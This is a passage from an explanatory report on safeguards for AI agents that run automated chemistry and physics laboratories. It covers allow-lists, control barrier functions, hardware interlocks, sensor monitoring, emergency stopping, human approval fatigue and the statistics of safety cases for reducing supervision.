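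About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went into the campaign record without a second approval. The researcher was authorized to make this change, and the campaign used exactly 20 injections. But a careless change could have gone through the same way, and every later check would have enforced the wrong limit.

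Nobody used the emergency stop during the campaign, so its behaviour in a real run is unknown. It is designed to block new submissions but let an injection already under way finish, which is reasonable for a seven-minute analysis. In the neutralisation, the same kind of stop would leave the pump adding sodium hydroxide for up to half an hour.

Liu and colleagues also state that their checks don't assess chemical hazards. People prepared the plate by hand, and the agent chose only what to measure and in what order. The campaign is good evidence that an agent can work for hours within limits on a real instrument, but it provides no evidence about an agent that mixes reagents.

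The team also replayed the stored measurements to see how the injection limit affected the agent's choices. With limits of 8 to 24 injections, the agent typically measured the best well around its seventh injection. With a limit of 28, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in order and reached the best one on its 21st injection. The team ran only one replay at that limit, so the difference may be due to chance. If it isn't, a high limit can make an agent less efficient.

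### Allow-lists and permitted actions in a bad order

An allow-list names the methods or actions that an agent may use, and the software refuses everything else. A list of forbidden actions would let through any dangerous action that nobody thought to include. If someone leaves an entry off an allow-list, usually a harmless run doesn't start.

Du and colleagues recommend a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. The gateway lets the agent read a named set of values and change only those its task requires. Because the gateway is separate from the agent's software, a change to the agent's code can't remove these limits.

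Allow-lists are harder to apply when the agent writes its own programs. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that addresses this for physics experiments on trapped ions. The software runs each script in a simulation and compares every operation with the limits for the device involved. If the script passes, the software issues a single-use authorisation for exactly that call. If the script uses a device for which nobody has set limits, the software blocks it and refers it to a person.

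Especially hazardous equipment has stricter limits. The software rejects any script that operates the gas valve or high-voltage line of the oxygen supply, and the agent has no connection to the oven that produces the atoms. A chemistry laboratory could restrict the valves on its gas cylinders in the same way.

Automatic approval works only for scripts whose operations don't depend on measurements made during the run. The simulated detector always returns zero, so the simulation follows only one of the paths the script could take. A person would have to review a neutralisation that adds alkali until the pH reaches 7, for example. Wang and colleagues guarantee only that the hardware is protected, and the software doesn't assess whether an experiment makes sense.

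Stored approvals can go out of date. When a script passes simulation, the software stores the approval and doesn't simulate identical copies again. If an operator later tightens a limit, the old approval remains valid until the operator cancels it. A laboratory that lowers its maximum reactor temperature after a near miss would therefore have to find and cancel every approval it gave under the old limit.

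*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* notes that a list of permitted operations can still allow an unsafe sequence. "Close the vent" and "add soda solution" may both be on the list, but doing them in that order in a vessel of vinegar traps the gas from the reaction.

One remedy is to forbid certain combinations of equipment states, such as pumping into a vessel with a closed vent. Another is to give the agent tools that each carry out several steps. Du and colleagues would give it one tool for taking an image instead of separate controls for the motors, shutter and detector. Similarly, a "neutralise" tool could open the vent, start the stirrer and add the alkali slowly, in a fixed order, while the agent chooses only the volumes. This prevents the agent from getting the order wrong but limits it to experiments for which someone has written a tool.

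Permissions can also let a model read data without letting it change equipment settings on its own. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes a system that lets an agent analyse data freely but requires a person's approval before it changes anything in the control system. The agent must first produce a complete plan, which the user can edit or reject. Users can change the approval settings by typing a command during a session, so the protection depends on who may use that command. The system runs at a particle accelerator in Berkeley, and its other published example is a tutorial about a wind farm.

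### Operating limits as a set of conditions

*Safe-SDL*, published in February 2026, proposes a more general way to define what a laboratory system may do. It borrows the idea of operating limits from self-driving cars, which may drive themselves only under stated conditions. Each limit becomes a quantity that has to stay at or below zero. For the neutralisation, a laboratory might write:

- temperature − 60 °C ≤ 0
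- liquid volume − 1,200 mL ≤ 0
- 200 rpm − stirring speed ≤ 0, whenever the pump is running

*Safe-SDL* would express chemical compatibility, the order of steps and the areas a robot arm must avoid as conditions that must all hold for the system to be within its limits. Software can check these conditions together if it knows the current values. A probe can measure temperature, but the volume often comes from a record of what the pumps should have delivered, which may be wrong.

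A system can be within its limits but already unable to stay there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. It hasn't hit the wall, so it has broken no limit, but it can no longer stop in time. They therefore distinguish allowed states, which are within the limits, from safe states, in which the controls can also keep the system within them. A laboratory reactor at 58 °C is allowed under a 60 °C limit, but whether it is safe depends on how fast it is warming and whether anything can cool it.

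### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a formula that restricts how fast equipment may approach a limit. The closer the equipment gets, the more slowly it must approach. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) set out the method for controllers that recalculate their commands in real time, mainly for use in cars.

Take a water bath with a limit of 60 °C. The margin, h, is the distance from the limit:

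h = 60 − T

Here T is the temperature in °C. In its simplest form, the rule is that the margin may not shrink faster than a constant, γ, times the margin itself:

dh/dt ≥ −γ × h

The margin shrinks exactly as fast as the water warms, so this gives a maximum heating rate:

dT/dt ≤ γ × (60 − T)

With γ set to 0.1 per minute, the rule permits the following rates:

| Temperature (°C) | Margin (K) | Fastest permitted heating (K per minute) |
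|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 58 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 |

A program called a safety filter applies the rule to each command. If the agent's command is to heat at 0.5 K per minute at 50 °C, the filter passes it unchanged. If the command is 3 K per minute, the filter reduces it to 1, the closest permitted value. At the maximum permitted rate, the water warms from 50 to 58 °C in about 16 minutes, then slowly approaches 60 °C without passing it. A larger γ lets the water heat faster but leaves less time to react if something goes wrong.

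The filter needs a model that predicts how the temperature responds to the heater. Suppose a flask standing in the bath contains a reaction that warms the water by 1 K per minute, which the model omits. The neutralisation would heat a litre of water at roughly this rate if both solutions were 5 mol/L. At 58 °C the filter still allows the heater to add 0.2 K per minute, so the water warms by 1.2 K per minute. The filter turns the heater off at 60 °C, but the reaction continues, and without any means of cooling, the filter cannot stop the temperature from passing the limit.

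Cooling would help but wouldn't fully restore the guarantee. The filter would increase the cooling as the water rose further above 60 °C. At 70 °C the cooling would reach 1 K per minute, exactly enough to balance the reaction, and the temperature would settle there. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows more generally that when something disturbs the system, the guarantee can still hold, but for a looser set of limits. A laboratory that knew the size of the disturbance could set the filter's limit at 50 °C to keep the water below 60 °C.

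Adding the reaction to the model doesn't solve the problem if the bath still has no cooling. At 58 °C the rule allows the water to warm by 0.2 K per minute, but the reaction alone warms it by 1 K per minute. Even turning the heater off breaks the rule, leaving the filter no permitted command. The same is true at any temperature above 50 °C. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) show how to calculate in advance where the filter will always have a permitted command, for systems described by linear equations.

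For an uncooled vessel, the adiabatic temperature rise gives a simpler test. The neutralisation with 5 mol/L solutions can warm the liquid by about 34 K, so it must start below 26 °C to stay under 60 °C, however carefully the filter controls the heater. *Safe-SDL* states that the method applies only if the controls have enough influence over the quantities that matter for safety.

The position of the probe also matters. A probe in the bath measures the temperature of the water, but the liquid in the flask is hotter because the heat comes from there. The filter could keep the water at 55 °C while the contents of the flask boiled.

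*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes the use of control barrier functions on a real F-16. The equations for an aircraft's motion are well established, whereas a chemist trying a new reaction may not know how much heat it will release. *Safe-SDL* acknowledges that new reactions may need cautious assumptions until someone has measured them. It reports no test of a control barrier function on a chemical reactor.

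### From request to confirmation

The filter adjusts equipment that is already running. To decide whether an operation may start at all, *Safe-SDL* proposes a fixed sequence of steps. For the addition of sodium hydroxide, it would work like this:

1. **Request.** The agent asks to add 500 millilitres over 30 minutes, and the system logs the request with the agent's reasons.
2. **Lock.** The system reserves the reactor and the pump so that no other job can use them, and it records the current sensor readings.
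3. **Simulate.** A software model of the laboratory predicts the whole addition, including any temporary peak in temperature.
4. **Test.** The system compares the prediction with the operating limits.
5. **Execute.** The pump starts, and the system aborts the run if the readings depart too far from the prediction.
6. **Confirm.** The system checks that the reactor has reached the intended state, then releases the lock.

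The simulation and the test can catch only what the software model includes. A simulator that leaves out the heat of the reaction, as MATTERIX's main equations do, would predict almost no warming even with solutions ten times too strong, so the request would pass.

*Safe-SDL* gives the example of an agent that plans to add all of a catalyst at once. A simulation predicts a dangerous rise in temperature, so the system rejects the plan, and the agent then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. *Safe-SDL* presents this as a documented intervention and credits it to UniLabOS, an operating system for automated laboratories.

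The paper that introduced the system, *UniLabOS* (2025), describes four demonstrations: a liquid handler, a two-step organic synthesis that made 5.3 grams of product, a battery-electrolyte facility and an electrolysis rig. The catalyst example isn't one of them. The electrolysis rig comes closest to a safety intervention. When a sensor detected that the water had become less pure, the software switched the power supply to a gentler mode to protect the catalyst. The software was responding to a measurement, whereas the catalyst example depends on a simulation that predicts the problem.

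*Safe-SDL* and *UniLabOS* also use the abbreviation CRUTD differently. In *Safe-SDL* it stands for create, read, undergo, test and do. In *UniLabOS* it stands for create, read, update, transfer and delete, which are operations on the record of the laboratory's materials. UniLabOS still checks a transfer before running it and confirms it afterwards, so it includes part of the sequence that *Safe-SDL* proposes.

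*Safe-SDL* is therefore best read as a design, since it leaves deployment results to future versions. It relies on descriptions of existing systems and on the models' poor results on LabSafety Bench. Those results are a good reason to want checks outside the model, but they don't show how well *Safe-SDL*'s checks work.

### A reaction has no undo

*Safe-SDL* models its sequence on database transactions. When a bank moves money between accounts, the database either completes both changes or restores both balances. If a laboratory operation fails, the sequence likewise calls for an abort with "appropriate rollback", but the paper doesn't explain what rollback would mean for chemicals that have already reacted.

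In *UniLabOS*, if a transfer doesn't end as expected, the rollback leaves the record as it was before the transfer, and the software reports an error. This works when a robot fails to pick up a vial, because the vial is still in its recorded position, but it is riskier for liquids.

Suppose the pump fails after adding 250 of the 500 millilitres of sodium hydroxide, and the software restores the old record, which lists only acid in the reactor. If the agent repeats the step, the reactor receives 750 millilitres in total, or 0.375 moles of alkali for 0.25 moles of acid. It then holds a caustic solution at about 0.1 mol/L, but its record lists salt water. The error message should prevent this, but only if a person or program acts on it before the retry.

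After a failed transfer, the vessel's contents should be recorded as "unknown" until someone measures them. Du and colleagues similarly advise that if the equipment doesn't answer a request, the software should find out what happened before sending it again, because the equipment may have accepted it. The software also shouldn't report a run as cancelled until the equipment confirms this. When the control software in *La Agente Óptima* restarts after a mid-campaign crash, it puts the robot in an error state and doesn't try to continue.

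The database analogy is still useful for locks and logs, but an abort has to be a new physical action, such as stopping the pump while the stirrer and cooling keep running. Someone has to plan that action before the run and check that it is safe at every stage, because the right response may change once the reaction has begun.

### Interlocks that work without the model or the network

All the software checks described so far depend on a working computer and accurate readings. If the probe slips out of the water bath and reads the room temperature of 22 °C, the filter calculates a margin of 38 K and allows heating at 3.8 K per minute for as long as the agent requests it. The agent and the simulation use the same reading, so they don't detect the problem either.

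An independent interlock avoids this by using its own sensor and switch. A cut-out with a separate probe could disconnect the heater at 65 °C, whatever the agent, the filter or the main probe indicates. The cut-out has to act directly on the power supply, because one that sends a message to the control software stops working when that software crashes.

Network failures are another reason to keep safety controls independent of the language model. Many agents rely on a model running in a distant data centre, and the connection may fail while a heater is on. *UniLabOS* therefore puts interlocks and time-critical control on computers inside the laboratory. If the outside connection fails, they continue with the tasks already queued. This avoids abandoning a reaction halfway, but equipment may keep heating and pumping when nobody outside can reach it.

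*Safe-SDL* describes a method for making materials that heats a sample above 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. Neither a person nor a language model could respond in time, so the protection has to be built into the equipment, for example by limiting the energy available for each heating pulse.

The interlock also has to control the right device. Cutting power to the heater doesn't stop a reaction that produces its own heat, so a reactor may need a second interlock that stops the pump. Cutting all the power could make matters worse, because it would also stop the stirrer and the cooling water. The designer therefore has to decide whether each device should be on or off after a fault.

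Some protective devices need no electricity or software. *Safe-SDL* recommends relief valves and rupture disks (thin plates that burst at a set pressure) for vessels that could build up pressure. An engineer has to make the valves and disks large enough for the fastest release of gas, and they have to discharge somewhere safe, such as an extraction duct.

Du and colleagues recommend that existing protection systems and the operator's override take precedence, whatever other checks a laboratory adds. They also recommend that a person confirm any action that can't be undone before it happens. In chemistry that could include adding almost any reagent, so a laboratory would have to decide which additions are serious enough to interrupt someone.

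## Supervising the run and stopping it

Anyone who must confirm an action or stop a run needs to know what is happening inside the equipment. Most of that information comes from sensors, because the person may be in another room or asleep at home. In the neutralisation, the most useful readings are the liquid's temperature, the amount of sodium hydroxide in the reactor and whether the stirrer is turning.

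### What each sensor can show

| What to watch | Typical sensor | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | A probe in the liquid | A crust on the probe slows its response. |
| Pressure | A gauge on the vessel | Solids can block the pipe to the gauge. |
| Liquid level | A level sensor, or a scale under the vessel | A scale can't distinguish acid from water. |
| Stirring | A speed sensor on the motor | The motor can keep turning after the blade breaks off. |
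| Leaks | A gas sensor, or a liquid sensor in the tray below | Sodium hydroxide solution gives off no vapour that a solvent sensor would detect. |
| Dropped or misplaced vessels | A camera, or a pressure sensor in the gripper | Clear glass is hard to make out in an image. |
| Fire | Smoke and heat detectors, or an infrared camera | The infrared camera covers only the area in front of it. |
| People nearby | Cameras and laser scanners | Equipment can hide a person. |

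Before the run, a camera can check that the deck is set up correctly. Qiu, Kamrany and colleagues (2026), in *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers*, used a webcam to compare an Opentrons robot's deck with the layout in the protocol. On a correctly prepared deck, the software gave the right result for 389 of 406 slot readings (95.8 percent). Fifteen of the 17 errors came from one metal block, which the software confused with a similar one in about half the images. The team hasn't yet measured how many genuine setup mistakes the software catches. The software can't block a run, so the operator has to notice the warning and respond.

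Pipetting faults are harder to detect. Liquid handlers that cost $100,000 to $300,000 can measure the pressure in each pipette and find the surface of the liquid, but the cheaper Opentrons OT-2 can do neither. *AEGIS*, which also checks protocols before a run, adds a webcam that films the pipette tip. In a test on recorded images, the system detected 23 of 36 planted faults and wrongly flagged six of ten normal wells. It caught five of the six cases in which the pipette dispensed nothing, but only one of six air bubbles.

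In live tests, a vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text, had to confirm each fault before the robot paused. The standard version caught three of five incomplete transfers with red dye, three of five with yellow and none of five with water, which is almost invisible in a clear tip. Both solutions in the neutralisation are clear, so a scale would be a better way to check its transfers. The robot took about 13 seconds to stop after a fault, partly because it finished its current operation first.

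Combining different sensors can help a robot detect hazards. *PREVENT* gives a mobile robot cameras and a gas sensor. If the robot finds a spill or an uncapped vial, it stops, messages a chemist and waits for permission to continue. Each sensor missed some hazards when used alone. Readings from open isopropanol often stayed below the gas alarm's threshold, and the camera missed an uncapped vial at the far end of a rack. The combined system made no errors in 60 runs, half of them with planted hazards. With only 30 hazard runs, though, the true miss rate could still be almost 10 percent. The cameras' software would also need more training for other tasks.

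### Chemist Eye

Several of PREVENT's developers at the University of Liverpool also built a system that monitors the whole room. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes its two kinds of camera station. One has speakers for warnings and a colour and depth camera that locates people. The other has an infrared camera pointed at a chosen spot, such as a hotplate. A central computer combines their data into a map of the people, robots and temperatures.

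The system responds to three problems:

- **A missing lab coat:** It freezes the mobile robots and plays a spoken warning. If the person still has no coat after ten minutes, it alerts staff through the messaging service Slack.
- **A person on the floor:** It alerts staff and tries to move the robots out of the way of anyone coming to help.
- **A high temperature:** It alerts staff and tries to move the robots away, because their lithium batteries could make a fire worse. The threshold was 55 °C in the tests.

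The software checks for a lab coat by asking a vision-language model what the person is wearing and searching the answer for words such as "coat". To move the robots, it gives the model a picture of the map and asks for the numbers of suitable positions.

The team tested Chemist Eye by replaying recordings from the Liverpool laboratory, because starting fires or staging emergencies near moving robots would have been unsafe. The first 400 images showed one worker at a time. Another 900 showed up to three people, some partly hidden. LLaVA-Phi3, a small model that runs without an internet connection, was 97.5 percent accurate on lab coats in the first set but 82.8 percent accurate in the second. The table shows the errors in the second set.

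| Model | Problem | Missed | False alarms | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | Person on the floor | 1.7% | 25.0% | 18.0 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | Person on the floor | 2.9% | 17.0% | 12.0 |
| YOLOv8-pose | Person on the floor | 36.7% | 2.3% | 0.009 |
| LLaVA-7B | Missing lab coat | 14.0% | 9.3% | 12.0 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | Missing lab coat | 23.3% | 11.0% | 5.8 |

YOLOv8-pose is a conventional vision program that locates parts of the body. It is far faster than the language models but often fails when part of the person is out of view.

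Munguia-Galeano and colleagues report that Chemist Eye spots possible hazards with 88 percent performance, but they don't explain how they calculated that figure. The best overall scores in the larger test were 90.3 percent for posture and 86.1 percent for lab coats, which average about 88. If that is the source, the figure covers only posture and clothing, not spills, leaks or fires. They give no miss rate for the infrared stations.

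The other headline figure, 95 percent, is how often LLaVA-7B chose acceptable positions for the robots in the accident test. It succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, which is consistent with a true success rate of about 76 to 99 percent. Much of the protection came from software that removed positions close to people or hazards before the model chose. Without that filter, the models usually failed, and in one set of ten fire trials LLaVA-7B put robots too close to the fire six times.

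Infrared readings reach the central computer in about 0.3 seconds, but a solvent fire could spread before the robots moved. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues consider a delay of 3 to 10 seconds acceptable for detecting a person on the floor. In the larger test, the two LLaVA models took 12 and 18 seconds.

The false alarms would also be hard to tolerate. If LLaVA-Phi3 checked one standing person every 12 seconds and wrongly raised an alarm 17 percent of the time, it would produce about 51 false alarms an hour. Requiring several detections in a row would reduce that number, but each extra check would delay a real alarm by 12 seconds.

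Chemist Eye's error rates are too high for a laboratory to rely on it as a primary safeguard against harm. Its developers say it isn't ready for full-scale use and that smoke detectors, fire alarms and emergency shut-offs should remain the primary measures. It could still be valuable as an additional safeguard, for instance by raising an alarm when someone working alone collapses. Letting it move robots is riskier than letting it send alerts, because a wrong decision could send a robot towards a fire. Newer models would probably make fewer errors, but a laboratory would need to repeat the tests with them.

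### Why stopping needs its own procedure

Even if a robot stops instantly, the chemicals in the reactor keep reacting. A European Commission bulletin (2016) reviewing 90 runaway-reaction accidents lists failed cooling as the most common cause and failed mixing as another. The more unreacted material the vessel contains when cooling fails, the more the temperature rises.

If the stirrer fails ten minutes into the half-hour addition of sodium hydroxide and the pump runs for another five minutes, about 83 millilitres of alkali could collect unreacted at the bottom. If both solutions are 5 mol/L, restarting the stirrer could release about 24 kilojoules almost at once and warm the 750 millilitres of liquid by nearly 8 K. At the correct 0.5 mol/L, the temperature would rise by less than 1 K. Whether a stop is safe may therefore depend on the concentration of the solutions.

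A pump that is adding reagent usually has to stop before maximum cooling starts. Cooling slows the reaction, so any reagent the pump is still adding can build up and react later, when the mixture warms.

Each step of a procedure needs a safe state, a condition in which the equipment can wait until someone arrives. For the neutralisation, the plan might be:

| When the fault occurs | What the equipment should do |
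|---|---|
| While the acid is going in | Stop the acid pump. The acid can wait in the reactor. |
| While the sodium hydroxide is going in | Stop the pump, but keep stirring and cooling. |
| When the stirrer fails during that addition | Stop the pump and keep cooling. Leave the stirrer off until a person has estimated how much alkali has collected. |
| While the mixture is cooling | Keep stirring and cooling. |
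| While an arm is carrying an open sample | Put the sample down in the nearest clear place. If the arm has touched a person, stop it immediately. |

The last row shows why a single emergency-stop button may not suit all the equipment. Stopping an arm at once can protect a person, but the reactor still needs cooling. This is also true during a power cut, so the European Commission's bulletin recommends considering backup power to finish a reaction safely. In the neutralisation, a battery could keep the stirrer and cooling running while the sodium hydroxide pump stays off.

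Equipment may stay dangerous after a correct shutdown. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, warns that insulation can keep a powder drier hot long after someone turns it off, and that leftover powder may then decompose. On a smaller scale, *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) notes that the metal parts of a plate-sealing machine can stay hot after use. Its proposed software would check the current state of each device before allowing the next action.

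*Automation in quantum logic experiments with cold molecular ions* (2025) describes software that a physics laboratory uses to time each routine and to shut the experiment down in a set order if a routine keeps failing. The software closes the laser shutters, stops the laser, turns off the oven and the molecular beam, removes the voltages from the ion trap and ends any remaining routines. The oven and a gas valve also have separate hardware timers, because a fault in either could ruin the vacuum.

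A delay may also make the right response impossible. In a 2012 accident at a Japanese chemical plant, a storage tank had too few thermometers to show that its contents were overheating. Staff learned of the problem when a worker saw white smoke, but by then the smoke kept them from adding the inhibitor that could have slowed the reaction. They sprayed the tank with water, which had worked in earlier incidents, but the tank exploded, killing a firefighter and injuring 36 other people.

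### Supervising at night and from home

Many automated laboratories run experiments overnight. *Inside a Self-Driving Lab for Materials Discovery* describes researchers who left experiments running and looked at the data the next morning. Ginkgo's Reshma Shetty told Michigan Public's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) that she now spends more time designing experiments because robots can carry them out overnight. People in these laboratories do much of their checking before or after the run.

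At A-Lab, a fault at night alerts a graduate student at home. A 15-minute delay matters little if a rack has jammed, but in the neutralisation with 5 mol/L solutions, a litre of uncooled liquid could warm by about 15 K in that time. The equipment therefore has to reach a safe state without waiting for anyone to answer the alert.

Software can resolve some faults without calling staff. In Automata's demonstration, Anthropic's Claude found a missing tube rack in a centrifuge, and the laboratory software moved it and continued the run. Automata, which sells the system, says that about 80 percent of errors involving its robot arm come from misplaced labware, so fixing these automatically could save staff many interruptions. However, a misplaced rack is much easier to fix than a spill.

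### Approval and vigilance

People are poor at watching for rare events. In experiments published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Supervising a reliable robot is a similar task. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues note that people who rely on automation can become overfamiliar with it and less careful about protective equipment.

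Approving requests may become just as routine if almost all of them are harmless. A person may stop reading them carefully, especially one who already trusts the model, as many researchers in the Notre Dame survey did. Even careful reviewers miss errors. The engineer who checked AutoLabs' procedures, for example, overlooked missing stirring commands. No one seems to have measured how often chemists approve a robot's request without reading it.

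False alarms, such as a daily warning about the same correctly placed metal block, probably make people even less attentive.

One remedy is to ask for approval less often. If a system requests 100 approvals a day, spending five minutes on each would take more than eight hours, so the reviewer will probably rush. If fixed rules handle the routine requests and send only five to a person, careful review takes 25 minutes. Those five might include the limits for a new series of experiments, an unusually hazardous addition and any restart after a fault. No person reviews the other 95, so the fixed rules have to catch any errors in them.

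A laboratory can use past accidents to choose which actions need approval. In one case in the European Commission's bulletin, operators who hadn't consulted the formula loaded about 30 tonnes of a reactive ingredient instead of 20. The vessel burst, killing three people and injuring 11. Someone checking the quantities before the reaction started could have caught the mistake, but approving each valve movement would probably have helped little.

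Fewer reviews also mean fewer chances to find subtle errors. *La Agente Óptima* cites a search for a catalyst in which a language model made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. The human team had spent 34.7 hours reasoning about 160 experiments, or about 13 minutes each, while the model took about an hour in total. Reviewing every experiment for 13 minutes would use up the time saved, so the laboratory has to choose which ones to inspect.

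The plain summaries that Tobias and Wahab recommend would be more useful for safety if they also gave the expected temperature rise, the changes since the last approved run and the plan for stopping the run. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) proposes a more detailed record for checking a run afterwards. The record links each line of code to video of the robot and a history of every well, so a scientist can go straight to the step that looks wrong.

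Some problems still need a person in the laboratory. In Ginkgo's project with OpenAI, the model specified a negative amount of water for some experiments. Technicians noticed and slightly increased the total volume, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. A simple range check could have found the error, but someone still had to decide how to respond.

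Staff on site can look into a vessel, replace a broken stirrer or clean up a spill, which a student at home cannot do. The staff need the authority to stop a run and instructions for the step it has reached. The instructions and the latest sensor readings should be available outside the room, so staff can judge whether it is safe to go in.

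## Judging whether the evidence is enough to reduce supervision

Keeping trained staff on site all night is expensive, so a laboratory whose robot has run well for months will want to send them home. Someone has to decide whether the robot's record justifies that. In fields such as rail and nuclear power, engineers support such decisions with a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for one stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) applies the method to AI and cites earlier templates for self-driving cars and advanced AI models.

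### A safety case for the neutralisation

| Part of the argument | What a laboratory might write |
|---|---|
| Claim | The robot may run the neutralisation overnight with nobody in the room. Fewer than 1 run in 1,000 will cause an incident that could injure someone. |
| Operating limits | Both solutions at 0.5 mol/L, half a litre of each, one named reactor, one named model version |
| Hazards | Overflow, alkali collecting unmixed, and a caustic product that the record lists as salt water |
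| Safeguards | A maximum concentration in the file, a maximum total volume, and an interlock that stops the pump when the stirrer fails |
| Evidence for each safeguard | Files with planted errors that the checker rejected, measured pump volumes, and tests in which someone stopped the stirrer on purpose |
| Remaining risk | Someone may fill a bottle with the wrong solution. |
| Conditions for withdrawing permission | Any overflow, a temperature above 30 °C, a failed interlock test, or a change of model, pump or reactor |

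This claim can be tested, unlike a claim that the system is simply "safe", because it names a procedure, its conditions and a rate.

Listing the hazards beside the safeguards can also reveal a hazard that has no safeguard. Here, no safeguard checks the contents of the bottles. The laboratory could accept that risk or have someone test a sample from each new bottle before the robot uses it.

### What autonomy levels describe

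Researchers often describe a laboratory's independence on a numbered scale, as engineers do for self-driving cars. Tobias and Wahab review two such scales, and *Safe-SDL* has its own. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses another for its proposed system to control and record experiments.

| Level | First scale in Tobias and Wahab | *Safe-SDL* | Zhang and colleagues |
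|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | A person controls everything and the AI advises. | Not used |
| 1 | Machines help with set tasks. | A person approves each step. | The robot follows a script or a remote operator. |
| 2 | Software also does some of the thinking, such as writing protocols. | The AI acts while a person watches continuously. | The robot follows a protocol using its cameras. |
| 3 | The system completes whole research cycles and needs people only for anomalies. | The AI acts alone within strict operating limits, with a person on standby. | The system adapts to measurements during an experiment. |
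| 4 | The system also revises its hypotheses. | The AI works for long periods with periodic oversight. | The system tests hypotheses across batches and instruments. |
| 5 | The system does all the research from a broad goal. | The AI is fully independent, which is not yet achievable. | Not used |

"Level 3" therefore means different things in different papers. On the first scale, it describes what the system can do, and Tobias and Wahab place a reaction optimiser from 1988 at that level. In *Safe-SDL*, it describes how closely people supervise the system. A laboratory could have a system that reaches Level 3 on the first scale and still watch it continuously.

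The other scale in Tobias and Wahab scores hardware and software separately and then combines the scores. Level 2 includes both a robot that carries out a whole workflow designed by a person and software that chooses successive rounds of experiments for a person to carry out by hand. The robot could spill a litre of alkali with nobody nearby, while the software relies on a chemist who is at the bench for every step. These levels can't replace a safety case because they don't measure how likely an accident is.

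### Promotion after hundreds of successful runs

*Safe-SDL* proposes moving a system from Level 2 to the more independent Level 3 after enough operations without an incident, "typically hundreds", to support its safety claims statistically. An incident or a broken limit automatically moves it back down. It can advance again only after people have found the cause and verified a fix.

Tying promotion to performance is better than tying it to a date, but *Safe-SDL* doesn't state what incident rate hundreds of clean runs would establish. A standard calculation gives the answer. If every run has the same chance p of an incident, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

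(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean runs the upper bound is 3/300, or about 1 percent.

| Clean runs in a row | Upper bound on the incident rate | Incidents per 1,000 runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 |

The true rate may be far below 1 percent, but 300 runs without an incident can't rule out a rate of ten in every 1,000. A laboratory might accept ten jammed racks, but it would not accept ten fires. Supporting the overnight claim of fewer than 1 incident in 1,000 runs would take about 3,000 runs without an incident, or 300 days at ten runs a day.

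A 300-run test is also poor at separating good systems from bad ones. About 5 percent of systems with a true rate of 1 in 100 and 22 percent of those with a rate of 1 in 200 would pass, while about a quarter of systems with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would fail.

The result is even weaker evidence if a laboratory restarts the count after every incident. A system with a constant 1 percent incident rate would still reach 300 consecutive runs without an incident, on average after about 1,900 runs and 19 incidents. *Safe-SDL* requires laboratories to fix the cause of an incident, which should prevent this if the fixes work. A safety case should therefore report every incident, including those before the latest count began.

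The rule of three also assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the 300 neutralisations came from 30 batches of ten, and each batch used the same bottles and calibration. If a bad bottle would spoil all ten runs, the laboratory has only 30 independent tests, and the upper bound rises to about 10 percent. Zhang and colleagues therefore count each batch as one test when its runs share conditions.

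### Testing safeguards on purpose

If the stirrer never failed in those 300 runs, they provide no evidence about the interlock that should stop the pump. Zhang and colleagues make this point about accident-free operation in general: its value depends on how many dangerous situations the system faced and how many it intercepted. They propose planting faults in controlled conditions and reporting four results:

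- how often the system broke a safety limit
- how many hazardous actions the safeguards intercepted
- how many normal actions they blocked by mistake
- how long the equipment took to reach a safe state after a fault

Planted faults can provide strong evidence quickly. Suppose maintenance records show that the stirrer fails in 1 run in 200. Someone fills the reactor with water and stops the stirrer 60 times, and the interlock stops the pump every time. By the rule of three, the interlock misses at most 5 percent of failures. The chance that the stirrer fails during a run and the interlock misses it is then at most 0.005 × 0.05, or 1 in 4,000. It would take about 12,000 ordinary runs without an incident to show the same.

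This calculation covers only one hazard, and the laboratory has to add the chances for the others. The result also depends on the failure rate in the maintenance records and on how realistic the planted faults are. For example, switching off a motor doesn't imitate a blade breaking off while the motor keeps turning.

Zhang and colleagues haven't yet run their evaluation. Their basic control software exists, but the model that would generate the actions is untrained, and most of the safety system is still a design. Their paper shares a corresponding author with *Safe-SDL*, so the two proposals don't independently support each other.

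### When old runs become weaker evidence

Evidence from earlier runs applies to a new run only if the two are alike in the ways that affect safety.

| Change | Evidence that becomes weaker | Evidence that mostly still holds |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or reworded prompt | How often the procedures contain errors | Tests of independent interlocks |
| Stronger solutions | Heat estimates and plans for stopping | Accuracy of the arm's movements |
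| New pump | Delivered volumes and stopping time | The heat released per mole |

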